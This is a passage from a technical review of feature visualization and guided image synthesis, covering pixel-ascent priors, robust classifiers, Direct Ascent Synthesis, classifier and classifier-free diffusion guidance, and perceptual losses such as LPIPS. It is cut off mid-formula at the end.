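Several networks made some of the same errors. A second AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same top label to 64% of the images evolved on the first, but both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6% of the images. About one image in five kept its label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class did not protect LeNet, even after 15 rounds, but it lowered AlexNet's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website into the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect the encoding's style.

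### Four remedies and the failures they address

Gradient ascent on pixels tends to produce fine-grained noise, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. *Feature Visualization* attributes some of the noise to network layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. These layers make the gradient stronger at some pixels than at others, in a checkerboard pattern.

Smoothness penalties reduce this noise directly, and blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which averages only pixels of similar colour, preserves real edges better. Smoothing can lower the score. When Nguyen and colleagues blurred more aggressively, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some pictures became clearer.

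Random shifts suppress patterns that work only at an exact position. Moving a one-pixel checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, which can reverse its effect on a unit, while a dog's face remains recognizable after the same shift. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, with new random values at each of 2,560 steps.

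Fourier parametrization is meant to slow the growth of noise. The optimizer adjusts the coefficients of waves instead of pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images. A step of a given size then changes coarse structure more than fine detail. Every image can still be reached and the maxima stay the same, but the search may end at a different maximum. The article leaves open whether the method favours natural images or only speeds up the search. The method still seemed to reduce noise when all other priors were switched off.

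These three remedies can still leave smooth, stable patterns that resemble no real object. A learned generator addresses this problem by supplying the structure of natural images, but then it is harder to tell which parts of the picture are there because of the feature.

The images also depend on whether the optimizer maximizes a class's probability or its logit. An optimizer can raise the probability by suppressing the evidence for every other class. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from maximizing the logit, even though a logit can also contain a component irrelevant to the classification. Maximizing the probability works well when the prior is a strong generator.

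### Ascent on robust classifiers

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed the network, whereas the remedies above change the search. To train a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they searched for the small change to each training image that increased the loss most, then updated the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Plain gradient ascent on the trained classifier produced recognizable images of the target class without a smoothness penalty or a generator. A likely reason is the off-manifold robustness that Srinivas and colleagues describe.

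The starting point explains part of the effect but cannot explain all of it. Each run began with a random sample from a normal distribution fitted to real images of the class, which supplies typical colours and a rough layout, and the result had to stay within a fixed distance of that sample. But in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) started from the same photographs and allowed the same amount of change for each network. The ordinary network produced grain, while the robust ones produced features of the target class.

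Accuracy cannot explain the difference either. Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier was a much better target than the AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues fooled, even though it labelled only 45% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 57% for AlexNet.

The measured quality of the images depended on the metric. Their Inception Score, which rewards images that a fixed classifier labels confidently and that span many classes, was 259.0 on ImageNet, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. Their FID was far worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers and so receive confident labels. Ascent can also add only features that the classifier uses. One robust classifier of horses and zebras relied on the background, so maximizing its output changed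 the background instead of the animal.

Kaur and colleagues obtained robustness in a different way, by averaging a network's output over random noise:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients at noisy copies of the image, estimated from 20 copies per step. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the search tended to scatter features of the target class across the image, while with $\sigma = 1$ it tended to produce a single object. The images often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

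Ascent with random shifts also averages gradients over altered copies of the image. A robust detector and a prior that perturbs the image can therefore be two descriptions of the same calculation, although Kaur and colleagues also trained the underlying network on noisy images. (Robust classifiers can guide diffusion models as well, as in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).)

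### Direct Ascent Synthesis

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained pictures from ordinary networks by changing only the search method. Their detector was CLIP, which converts images and captions into vectors of 512 numbers, so that matching pairs point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's.

The method writes the image as a sum of components $P_r$ with $r \times r$ pixels each, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224:

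$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The method enlarges every component to full size, adds them, and uses the tanh function to map the sum to brightness values between 0 and 1. The optimizer adjusts all components at once. Using a sum changes how fast different patterns grow, but it doesn't restrict which images are possible, since the finest component could represent almost any image by itself.

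To see how, let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the sum inside the tanh, and let the matrix $U_r$ enlarge component $r$ by repeating its pixels. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the sum by $\eta \sum_r U_r U_r^{\top} g$. The transpose $U_r^{\top}$ adds up the gradient over the block of pixels that one coarse pixel covers. Fine noise mostly cancels within a block, whereas a consistent push to brighten the whole region accumulates. A wave with $f$ cycles across the image benefits from every component with at least about $2f$ pixels per side. If all sizes from 1 to 224 are present, its amplitude grows roughly in proportion to

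$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224}\left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2 \approx \frac{224^2}{2f} - 224.$$

When their gradients are equally strong, a wave with 2 cycles grows more than ten times as fast as one with 20, so the sum acts much like Fourier parametrization.

Random changes to the image also protect against noise. The optimizer works on a canvas of 336 × 336 pixels, shifts it by up to 56 pixels in each direction, crops it to 224 × 224 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each of the 100 steps averages the gradient over 32 such variants and three CLIP models. One model is enough, and the other two improve the result only slightly. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

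CLIP also gives high scores to pictures of words. To keep the text of the prompt from appearing in the image, Fort and Whitaker subtracted a multiple of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They also added wording to the prompt that favoured polished rendering and discouraged overlapping images. The prompts therefore supply part of the prior, and without that part the method can produce images that exploit CLIP's scoring, much like the number written above the turtles.

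The most informative experiment is an ablation with three images. Ascent on raw pixels gave noise. Adding the random changes and the extra CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent scene. Then replacing the raw pixels with the sum of components gave a natural-looking picture. No network's weights changed. The last comparison is the easiest to interpret because only the parametrization changes, while the one before it changes two things at once.

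Fort and Whitaker also report that the power of the waves in a generated image falls as $1/f^2$, as it does in photographs. The parametrization alone could produce this spectrum, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. By the calculation above, a gradient of pure noise, with equal power at all frequencies, would produce amplitudes that fall roughly as $1/f$. Power is amplitude squared, so it would fall roughly as $1/f^2$.

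The rest of the evidence is mostly visual. It consists of 18 images from varied prompts, four runs each for two other prompts, and examples of reconstruction, inpainting and style transfer. Quality varies between runs and prompts, and Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns.

### Do the pictures transfer to other models?

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, which reads both text and images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the activations at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then optimized an image until its activations at the same layer pointed in a similar direction, and asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimization, what the image showed.

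The experiments covered more than 100 concepts at seven layers. For images made from layer 1, GPT-5 recognized over half of the animals, about half of the activities and around 70% of the seasons. But the question named the category, so a random guess among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. When the question didn't name the category, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals. It almost never recognized famous people or nationalities at any layer.

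Recognition fell to nearly zero for most categories at layers 15 and 20. In a separate measurement at roughly these layers, the directions for "apple" and "orange" were closer to the activations for white noise than to those for photographs of either fruit, which may explain the drop. An effective optimizer will produce noise from such a score. In InternVL 3, a different model, this anomaly did not appear and animals remained recognizable at the middle layers. Checking whether a score ranks photographs above noise takes little compute and can reveal the problem before any optimization.

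Many of the images contained written words instead of the object, even at layer 1, but Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. They also say that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 recognized. Transfer shows that two models respond to the same pattern, but people may not see that pattern.

### Matching real images and separating features

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with matching the activations of real images. The method takes real images that activate the chosen unit, or real images of the chosen class, and records how strongly each channel of several layers responds across the picture. It then adjusts a new image until its responses have the same distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and matches the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and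 so on. This discourages covering the image with copies of a dog's ear, which would create more strong responses than real photographs do. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so grass behind a bird counts for little when the unit responds to beaks.

CLIP, used as a held-out detector, identified the class in 66.6% of the images VITAL made from a ResNet-50, close to the 69.1% for real photographs. The figure was 6.7% for Fourier parametrization and 12.9% for MACO, a method that sets the strength of every frequency to that of a typical image and adjusts only the positions of the waves. MACO's low score shows that a natural frequency spectrum does not guarantee a recognizable picture. Participants in a 58-person user study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret.

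Two other results show why the choice of evaluator matters. DeepInversion, an older method that maximizes the class logit while matching simpler feature statistics, had a better FID than VITAL on the ResNet-50 (35.8 against 58.8). But this FID used the ResNet-50's own features, and CLIP identified only 29.9% of DeepInversion's images. The ResNet-50 itself assigned the intended class to just 21.3% of the Fourier images, which can happen because raising one logit does not stop another from rising further.

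The improvement makes it harder to tell which features the chosen unit uses, because an image that matches the features of real pineapples should look like a pineapple regardless. The relevance weights reduce this problem, but they depend on a separate method for estimating relevance.

A picture can also be unclear because the unit being optimized responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared such features with raw channels at one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. They optimized the compressed image that the generator works on, then decoded it.

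Optimizing an image for one raw channel produced a mixture of eyes, paws and feathers. The search did raise the channel's activation, which reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation. Optimizing for one autoencoder feature consistently produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. The real images that activated this feature shared no object or texture, only that diagonal composition, which would have been hard to notice without the optimized images.

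Every run, for both kinds of feature, collapsed into noise unless it started from a prepared image, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski made by amplifying the feature while the generator ran. For the diagonal feature, these prepared images showed fairly uniform grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal structure, so the shared direction must have come from the optimization. The comparison between the two kinds of feature is less conclusive because it rests on visual judgment, covers one layer, and uses priors tuned by eye separately for each kind.

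### What a recognizable picture leaves open

In Fort and Whitaker's ablation, the networks contained the same information whether the search produced noise or a picture. Noise therefore does not prove that a network has failed to learn what an object looks like. It also does not follow that a recognizable picture proves the network has learned this, or shows what the feature means.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes optimized pictures the same way as photographs. For each class of GoogLeNet, they made a picture that maximized the class's output and compared its activations with those from photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimized pictures scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two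 thirds of the layers, and similarity increased only in the last third. The test covered one network and one visualization method, so pictures made with stronger priors might score higher.

They also proved a limit that no prior can remove. Even if someone knows a unit's highest and lowest values and which inputs produce them, the best guaranteed prediction for any other input is the midpoint, which can be wrong by half the range, unless they make strong further assumptions about the unit. For example, two units might both respond with 1 to the same optimized picture of a dog, but one responds with 0.9 to every photograph of a dog and the other with 0.1. If their lowest values also coincide, activation maximization cannot distinguish them. The theorem covers the worst case, and trained units may be much more predictable, but finding out requires testing other inputs.

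*Feature Visualization* gives a small example of such a check. One optimized picture for a GoogLeNet unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the search had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it supported this reading and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Looking only at the most strongly activating photographs can also mislead. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a classifier to change which photographs these were while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized pictures to suggest what a feature does, not to confirm it.

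## Experiments that steer an image generator as it samples

Gradient ascent on pixels depends on hand-designed priors, such as random shifts or a special parametrization. A diffusion model supplies a learned prior at every sampling step, so adding a detector's gradient to those steps tests how much a good generator reduces the problems with pixel ascent.

### The guided sampling step

A diffusion model turns a noisy image $x_{t+1}$ into a slightly cleaner one by drawing from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. To draw an image of class $y$ instead, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate by the classifier's probability for that class:

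$$p(x_t \mid x_{t+1}, y) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{t+1})\; p(y \mid x_t)$$

Sampling from this product exactly is impractical. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore approximate the classifier's log-probability near $\mu$ by a linear function with gradient $g = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$, evaluated at $\mu$. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the product is then

$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + (x-\mu)^\top g \;=\; -\tfrac12 (x-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g) + \text{const}.$$

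This is another normal distribution with the same covariance and its mean moved by $\Sigma g$. With a guidance scale $s$, each step of the sampler draws

$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + s\,\Sigma g,\; \Sigma).$$

The approximation works if the classifier's gradient barely changes over the distance of one step. Small steps help, but a classifier whose gradient fluctuates over even shorter distances could still violate this condition, and the theorem on guidance error also has to exclude such classifiers.

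Multiplying the gradient by $s$ has the same effect as replacing $p(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)^s$. Suppose the classifier gives one image a 90% probability of being a corgi and another 50%. When $s = 1$, the classifier term gives the first image 1.8 times the weight of the second. When $s = 10$, the ratio rises to $1.8^{10}$, or about 357.

### The gains of 2021 and the loss of variety

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on ImageNet photographs after adding the same kinds of noise that the generator removes. They first guided a generator trained without labels. At a gradient scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the requested class, but the images did not look like that class. Higher scales brought the probability close to 100% and produced recognizable objects. Optimizing harder against the classifier improved the images, which would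 be surprising if the classifier's errors had dominated the gradient.

They also guided a generator that already took the class label as an input. For images of 256 × 256 pixels, the results were:

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
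| With labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Precision measures how realistic individual images are, as the share of generated images whose features fall within the range of real ones. Recall measures variety, as the share of real images whose features fall within the range of generated ones. For the generator with labels, raising the scale from 1 to 10 improved precision but cut recall from 0.52 to 0.32. FID, which depends on both, was better at 1 than at 10.

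These results put diffusion models ahead of GANs in 2021. At 128 × 128 pixels, the guided model had an FID of 2.97, against 6.02 for BigGAN-deep, and higher recall (0.59 against 0.35). Newer generators have since scored better, but gaining realism still means losing variety.

### Why the scale misses its intended target

At scale $s$, the intended distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$. This is also the KL-penalized optimum when the score is the classifier's log-probability and the penalty has weight $1/s$. Guidance samples from this distribution at a scale of 1 if both networks are exact and the steps are small, but it generally does not at other scales.

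The reason is that, at each noise level, the sampler needs the density gradient of the intended distribution with noise added. Guidance instead adds noise to the original distributions before raising them to a power, and the order of these operations changes the result.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the error. Suppose images of the class follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and images in general vary so widely that their density gradient is negligible. A guidance scale of 2 should square the class density, which gives a variance of 1/2. After adding noise of variance 9, the correct variance is 9.5. Guidance instead squares the noisy density, which has variance 10, so the result has variance 5. It therefore pulls samples towards the centre almost twice as strongly as it should.

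These errors accumulate across the noise levels. With small steps and a lot of starting noise, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step ends with a variance near 1/3, and a deterministic sampler ends with a variance near 0. Both samplers concentrate the samples more than intended.

The same problem affects classifier-free guidance, a variant without a separate classifier. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove that neither of the two common samplers generates the intended distribution, and that the guidance scale affects each sampler differently. One of these samplers adds fresh noise at each step. In the limit of infinitely small steps, guiding it is equivalent to alternating between two operations. The first denoises the image as an unguided, class-conditional model would, and the second moves it towards a sharpened version of the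 current noisy distribution. The guidance scale therefore controls how much the sampler sharpens, but its value does not have the meaning that Bayes' rule suggests.

### Guidance as an attack on the metric

FID and the Inception Score rely on the Inception network, an image classifier. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans worried that an attack on the guiding classifier might also improve both metrics.

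To test whether guidance needs a classifier at all, Ho and Salimans trained one diffusion model to work both with and without labels, by randomly withholding the label for some of the training images. Withholding it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% was worse. When sampling, they ran the model twice per step and combined the two density gradients:

$$(1+w)\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid y) \;-\; w\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

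Here $w = 0$ means no guidance. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two gradients is the gradient of $\log p_t(y \mid x)$, so the generator alone provides the classifier's term.

On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, the FID fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at $w = 0.3$, better than classifier guidance's 2.97. It then rose to 21.53 at $w = 4$, while the Inception Score climbed from 82 to 421. With 128 steps, which makes the amount of computation more comparable because each step runs the model twice, the best FID was 3.02.

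These results show that a sampler can make large gains on classifier-based metrics without using a classifier's gradient. Ho and Salimans did not measure how much adversarial patterns contributed to the earlier gains, so those patterns may still explain some of them. Ho and Salimans argue that their steps cannot count as a gradient-based attack, because the difference between two learned density gradients is generally not the gradient of any classifier. That is formally correct, but the difference still approximates such a gradient and can contain errors of its own.

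Low variety within each class could also explain the high Inception Score and poor FID of Santurkar and colleagues' images. In this experiment, classifier-free guidance at 64 × 64 pixels and $w = 4$ produced a similar combination, with an Inception Score of 260.2 and an FID of 26.22. The Inception Score does not reward variety within a class, so a generator that draws nearly the same recognizable malamute every time can score well even if no one would mistake its images for real ones.

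Classifier-free guidance has become the usual way to make text-to-image models follow a prompt. It cannot use an arbitrary detector trained later, because the generator has to learn the labels or captions itself. It also still reduces the variety of the images, and strong guidance oversaturates their colours.

### How far variety collapses

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how guidance affects variety in a simplified model. It represents the images for one prompt as several normal clusters of equal width, all at the same distance from a common centre. It represents the images generated without a prompt as a single normal distribution at that centre, because models produce cruder images without a prompt in practice.

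The combined density gradient can be written as $\gamma\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid y) + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $\gamma = 1 + w$. In this model, guidance moves each cluster $\gamma$ times as far from the centre, which exaggerates the cluster's distinctive features. It also makes images more common the closer their starting noise was to zero, so the samples vary less around the image generated from exactly zero noise. This second effect is limited because the factor that favours the zero-noise image never gets narrower than one of the original clusters, however large $\gamma$ becomes.

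Experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B, and several ImageNet generators agreed with these predictions. In one test, the researchers chose prompts for which FLUX split its images about evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated images from 512 starting noises at each scale, and a vision-language model sorted the images. The version that appeared in the zero-noise image became more common as the scale rose, but the other version did not disappear. Because exactly zero noise often produced damaged images, the researchers approximated it by removing the coarse structure from ordinary noise.

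The theorem's limit on collapse assumes that each cluster is as wide as the whole unprompted distribution. In the one-dimensional example above, the class was much narrower than images in general, and the deterministic sampler's variance shrank towards zero. The experiments therefore give better evidence than the theorem does that real generators keep some variety, but they cover only a few models and prompts.

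### Classifiers that have never seen noise

Classifier guidance still has the advantage that one generator can work with many detectors, but most existing detectors have seen only clean images. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) measured how badly such a classifier fails on noisy images. They generated pictures of four kinds of sports ball on a white background and trained two identical small classifiers, one on clean pictures and the other on noisy ones. (They call the second classifier "robust", but it wasn't trained against adversarial attacks.) The clean-trained classifier identified 99.2% of clean pictures but only 26.65% of noisy ones, where guessing would give 25%. The noise-trained one identified 64.1% of the noisy pictures, many of which have no visible structure.

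The researchers then compared the direction of the guidance at each step with its direction at the previous step. The two directions were similar throughout sampling for the noise-trained classifier. The clean-trained classifier's guidance was almost perpendicular from one step to the next, as two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be, so it mostly failed to accumulate.

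They tried two remedies. One, clean-image prediction, gives the classifier the generator's estimate of the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the variance that still comes from the image. The other remedy smooths the gradients over successive steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that keeps running averages. The results were:

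| Guiding classifier | Remedy | FID | Images it assigns to the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | none | 26.6 | 96.9% |
| Noise-trained | both | 34.5 | 78.1% |
| Clean-trained | none | 126.5 | 15.6% |
| Clean-trained | clean-image prediction | 103.3 | 39.1% |
| Clean-trained | smoothing | 127.5 | 15.6% |
| Clean-trained | both | 24.3 | 85.9% |

Without a remedy, the clean-trained classifier did not recognize most of the images it had guided. Exploitation would have produced a high score, so it doesn't explain this failure. Smoothing alone didn't help because the average of uninformative gradients is still uninformative. Each FID compares only 64 generated images with 64 real ones, so the repaired classifier's small advantage over the noise-trained one (24.3 against 26.6) means little. The values in the last column also come from the guiding classifier itself, not a held-out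 detector.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, repeated the comparison with 50,176 generated images per setting. On small photographs of celebrities' faces, a clean-trained classifier of gender fell to guessing before the noising process was a quarter complete. Predicting the clean image restored much of its accuracy, but its gradients still changed more from step to step than those of a noise-trained classifier. The researchers then replaced each gradient $g_t$ with a moving average,

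$$v_t = 0.99\,v_{\text{previous}} + 0.01\,g_t,$$

starting from zero, so that the unreliable gradients at the beginning of sampling had little influence. With both remedies, the FID measured against real photographs of the requested class fell to 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any scale they tried. Adam did less well here than the simple average. The larger samples make this much stronger evidence than *GradCheck* that a clean-trained classifier can be a usable guide.

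Even a usable classifier can stop guiding too early. Writing $f_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_x \log p_y = \nabla_x f_y - \sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x f_i.$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, the sum approaches $\nabla_x f_y$ and the gradient vanishes, so overconfidence reduces the quality of guided samples even when the classifier's answer is correct. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) found that the most confident quarter of their samples kept near-perfect confidence for most of sampling, even while the pictures were unfinished. They added a penalty that grows when the predicted probabilities concentrate on a single class, which keeps the gradient active. With an off-the-shelf classifier, their method reached an FID of 2.13 on ImageNet at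 128 × 128 pixels.

### Guiding with a robust classifier

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad combined training on noisy images with the kind of robust training that Santurkar and colleagues had used. They added noise to each training image, searched for a small further change that made the classifier err, stopped as soon as it did, and trained on the result. If the search had continued past that point, the changes would have overwhelmed the classifier early in training, when heavy noise already hid most of the image.

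They used Dhariwal and Nichol's generator with labels at 128 × 128 pixels and changed only the classifier and the guidance scale:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust noise-trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The improvement in FID over the ordinary classifier was small and came with lower recall. The robust classifier's advantage was clearer in a survey. For each of 200 classes, Kawar and colleagues generated one image with each classifier from the same random seed and asked people which was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest favoured neither. Among people who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the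 ordinary classifier's in 31.5%.

Human judgments avoid the risk that images guided by one classifier merely fool another. But each classifier ran at its own best guidance scale, 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Stronger guidance tends to make individual images look better but reduce variety, which people cannot see when comparing two images at a time. The survey therefore supports using the robust classifier to guide individual images, though part of its advantage may come from the higher scale.

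### Guiding with the generator's own features

A guide does not have to be a classifier. Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues (2026), in *REPA-G*, take the features of a real image, the anchor, and steer the generator until its own internal features match them. They divide the image into $N$ patches, scale each patch's feature vector to length 1, and define a potential that measures the average similarity:

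$$V = \frac{a_1 \cdot b_1 + a_2 \cdot b_2 + \dots + a_N \cdot b_N}{N}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature vector of patch $n$ in the image being generated, and $b_n$ is the feature vector of patch $n$ in the anchor. At each step the sampler adds $\lambda \nabla_x V$ to the density gradient, so $\lambda$ acts as a guidance scale. This corresponds to classifier guidance with a detector whose probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda V)$.

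They compared three generators with similar architectures. SiT learned only to remove noise. REPA also learned to align its internal features with those of DINOv2, a frozen vision network that learned from images without labels. REPA-E extends this alignment to the autoencoder that compresses the images. For each generator, the researchers took features from 50,000 ImageNet training images and generated one image from each, without class labels. They matched either the full map of patches or only the average over the whole image. The FIDs with the generators' own features as the target were:

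| Generator | No guidance | Full feature map | Average feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT (unaligned) | 45.02 | 71.35 | 65.99 |
| REPA (aligned) | 26.58 | 2.09 | 6.26 |
| REPA-E (aligned) | 15.07 | 2.15 | 2.50 |

Guidance made the unaligned generator much worse, even though the guidance used features from the same network that supplied the prior. Evaluations with held-out networks were consistent with the FIDs. When the full map was the target, the CLIP feature similarity between generated images and their anchors was 0.43 for SiT and 0.71 for both aligned generators.

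The very low FIDs overstate the method's ability to create new images. With a full feature map and a large $\lambda$, the sampler comes close to reconstructing the anchor, and copies of real photographs have realistic statistics. The average feature is a fairer test because it doesn't record where things are in the picture. The contrast between SiT and REPA-E also appeared with anchors from COCO, a collection of photographs that the generators had not trained on. Full-map guidance worsened SiT's FID from 45.13 to 77.26 and improved REPA-E's from 36.23 to 5.70.

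Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues attribute the difference to how the features are organized. Images with similar features show similar things in the aligned generators but often do not in SiT. Alignment also trains the generator to predict a clean image's features from a noisy version, which is something like the clean-image prediction that *GradCheck* added afterwards. The comparison with SiT cannot separate these two benefits. Matching DINOv2 is not essential, since Self-Flow, a generator that learns to predict features from a less noisy version of the same image without any outside network, improved from 35.51 to 5.49.

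Good features alone are also not enough. When the researchers adapted an existing guidance method to use DINOv2 from outside the generator, it had an FID of around 80. The method may have needed different settings, but the result suggests that the route from the features back to the image matters as much as what the features represent.

### Where the generator's protection ends

Guidance can avoid the static that plain ascent on pixels produces because the generator's density gradient opposes changes that make an image improbable. Dhariwal and Nichol raised the scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. But raising the scale strengthens only the detector's gradient, not the density gradient. On the celebrity photographs, the noise-trained classifier improved the match with real images of the requested class up to a scale of about 40, and higher scales made it worse. A clean-trained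 classifier without any remedy pushed samples so far from the images the generator was trained on that the generator could not recover and produced no usable images.

At lower scales, the generator can still produce a plausible image of the wrong thing. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, showed this with one-dimensional data in two clusters, one per class. They replaced a flexible classifier with a linear one while keeping the generator and starting noise the same. At a scale of 1, many of the samples meant for one class ended up in the other cluster. The generator placed the samples among real data, but only the classifier determined which cluster they should go to.

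An attacker can exploit this gap. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards natural-looking images that classifiers mislabel. Its tests at several guidance strengths indicate that the steering works by the same mechanism as ordinary classifier guidance.

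## Comparisons of perceptual losses, judged by people and by other metrics

A perceptual loss measures an output's distance from one reference image, whereas classifier guidance steers a generator towards a class that many different images could fit. People can therefore check directly whether reducing a perceptual loss makes the output look more like the reference. Several research groups have done this, and the metrics that best predict people's ratings often work poorly as training objectives.

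### From pixel error to feature distance

Let $\phi_j(x)$ be the activations of layer $j$ of a frozen network for image $x$, with $C$ channels at $H \times W$ positions. Johnson and colleagues define the loss between an output $\hat y$ and a reference $y$ as

$$\ell(\hat y, y) = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\big\|\phi_j(\hat y) - \phi_j(y)\big\|_2^2.$$

If $\phi_j$ returned the image unchanged, this loss would be ordinary squared pixel error, which can be large between two copies of a photograph offset by a single pixel, although they look the same. Squared pixel error also favours blur. Suppose a blurred region could equally well have come from black and white stripes or from the same stripes with the colours swapped. With black as 0 and white as 1, guessing one pattern gives a squared error of 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. Uniform grey always gives 0.25, so a network trained on squared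 error outputs grey. A loss on a feature that responds to both striped patterns but not to grey favours stripes instead.

Super-resolution is the task of enlarging an image and filling in the missing detail. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) blame this averaging for the smooth textures that earlier super-resolution networks produced. They combined a feature loss with a discriminator, and people's quality ratings for the results were closer to those for the original photographs than the ratings for any earlier method were.

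Feature losses had already proved useful in style transfer. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels to match a photograph's activations in one layer and a painting's feature correlations in several. The correlation between two channels is the product of their activations, summed over all positions, so it records which features occur together but not where. Johnson and colleagues trained a network to do this in one pass, about 1,000 times faster than 500 steps of pixel optimization. Their super-resolution network recovered details such as eyelashes but also added a faint cross-hatch pattern.

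Perceptual losses came into use before anyone had tested them thoroughly against human judgment. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Feature distances from three ordinary classifiers agreed with 67.0% to 68.9% of the judgments, compared with 63.2% for pixel error. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Networks with random weights did little better than pixel error.

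Their metric, LPIPS, scales the activations at each position to length 1 and multiplies each channel by a learned weight before measuring the distance:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_{l} \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\; \big\| w_l \odot (a_{l,p} - a'_{l,p}) \big\|^2$$

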